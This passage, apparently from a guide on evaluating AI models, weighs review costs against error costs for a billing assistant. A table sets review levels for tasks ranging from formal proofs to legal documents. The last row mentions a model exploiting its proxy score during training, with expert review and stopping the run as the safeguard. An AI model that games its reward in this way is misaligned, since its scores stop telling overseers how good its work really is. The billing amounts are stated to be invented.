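The more often the tariffs or the assistant change, the more often the team has to pay for a new sample. If suppliers changed their tariffs once a year and the company never changed the assistant, it could rely on one $3,000 sample for months. If it releases a new version every month, fresh samples cost $36,000 a year. It may then do better to release less often or to move more of the work to code checks, which cost almost nothing to rerun.

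The table applies both considerations to the kinds of task discussed so far. The amounts for bills come from the invented example, so another team would need to use its own.

| Task | Cost of an error | How fast the task changes | Review it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs | A proof of the wrong theorem | Rarely, mostly when libraries change | Experts read the statement and its definitions; nobody reads the attempts |
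| Sums and stored totals | A few dollars | With each new tariff | Code checks every answer; a reviewer rechecks the stored totals when tariffs change |
| Ordinary tariff lookups | About $6, on many bills | With each tariff and each release | Reviewers read 300 passed and 200 flagged answers a month, and a new sample for each version |
| Large disputed bills | $150 or more | With each tariff and each release | A reviewer checks every answer before the customer sees it |
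| Explanations to customers | Confusion and lost customers | Slowly | Customers choose between versions; an expert reads 100 traces after each major change |
| Program code | Faults that later changes build on | With every accepted change | Tests run on every change; a maintainer reads it before it goes in |
| Legal and medical documents | Possibly catastrophic | Slowly, with laws and guidelines | An expert reads every document; more experts read the riskiest ones |
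| Training on open-ended tasks | A model that exploits its proxy score | Every few hundred training steps | Experts criticise fresh outputs during training and stop the run if quality falls |
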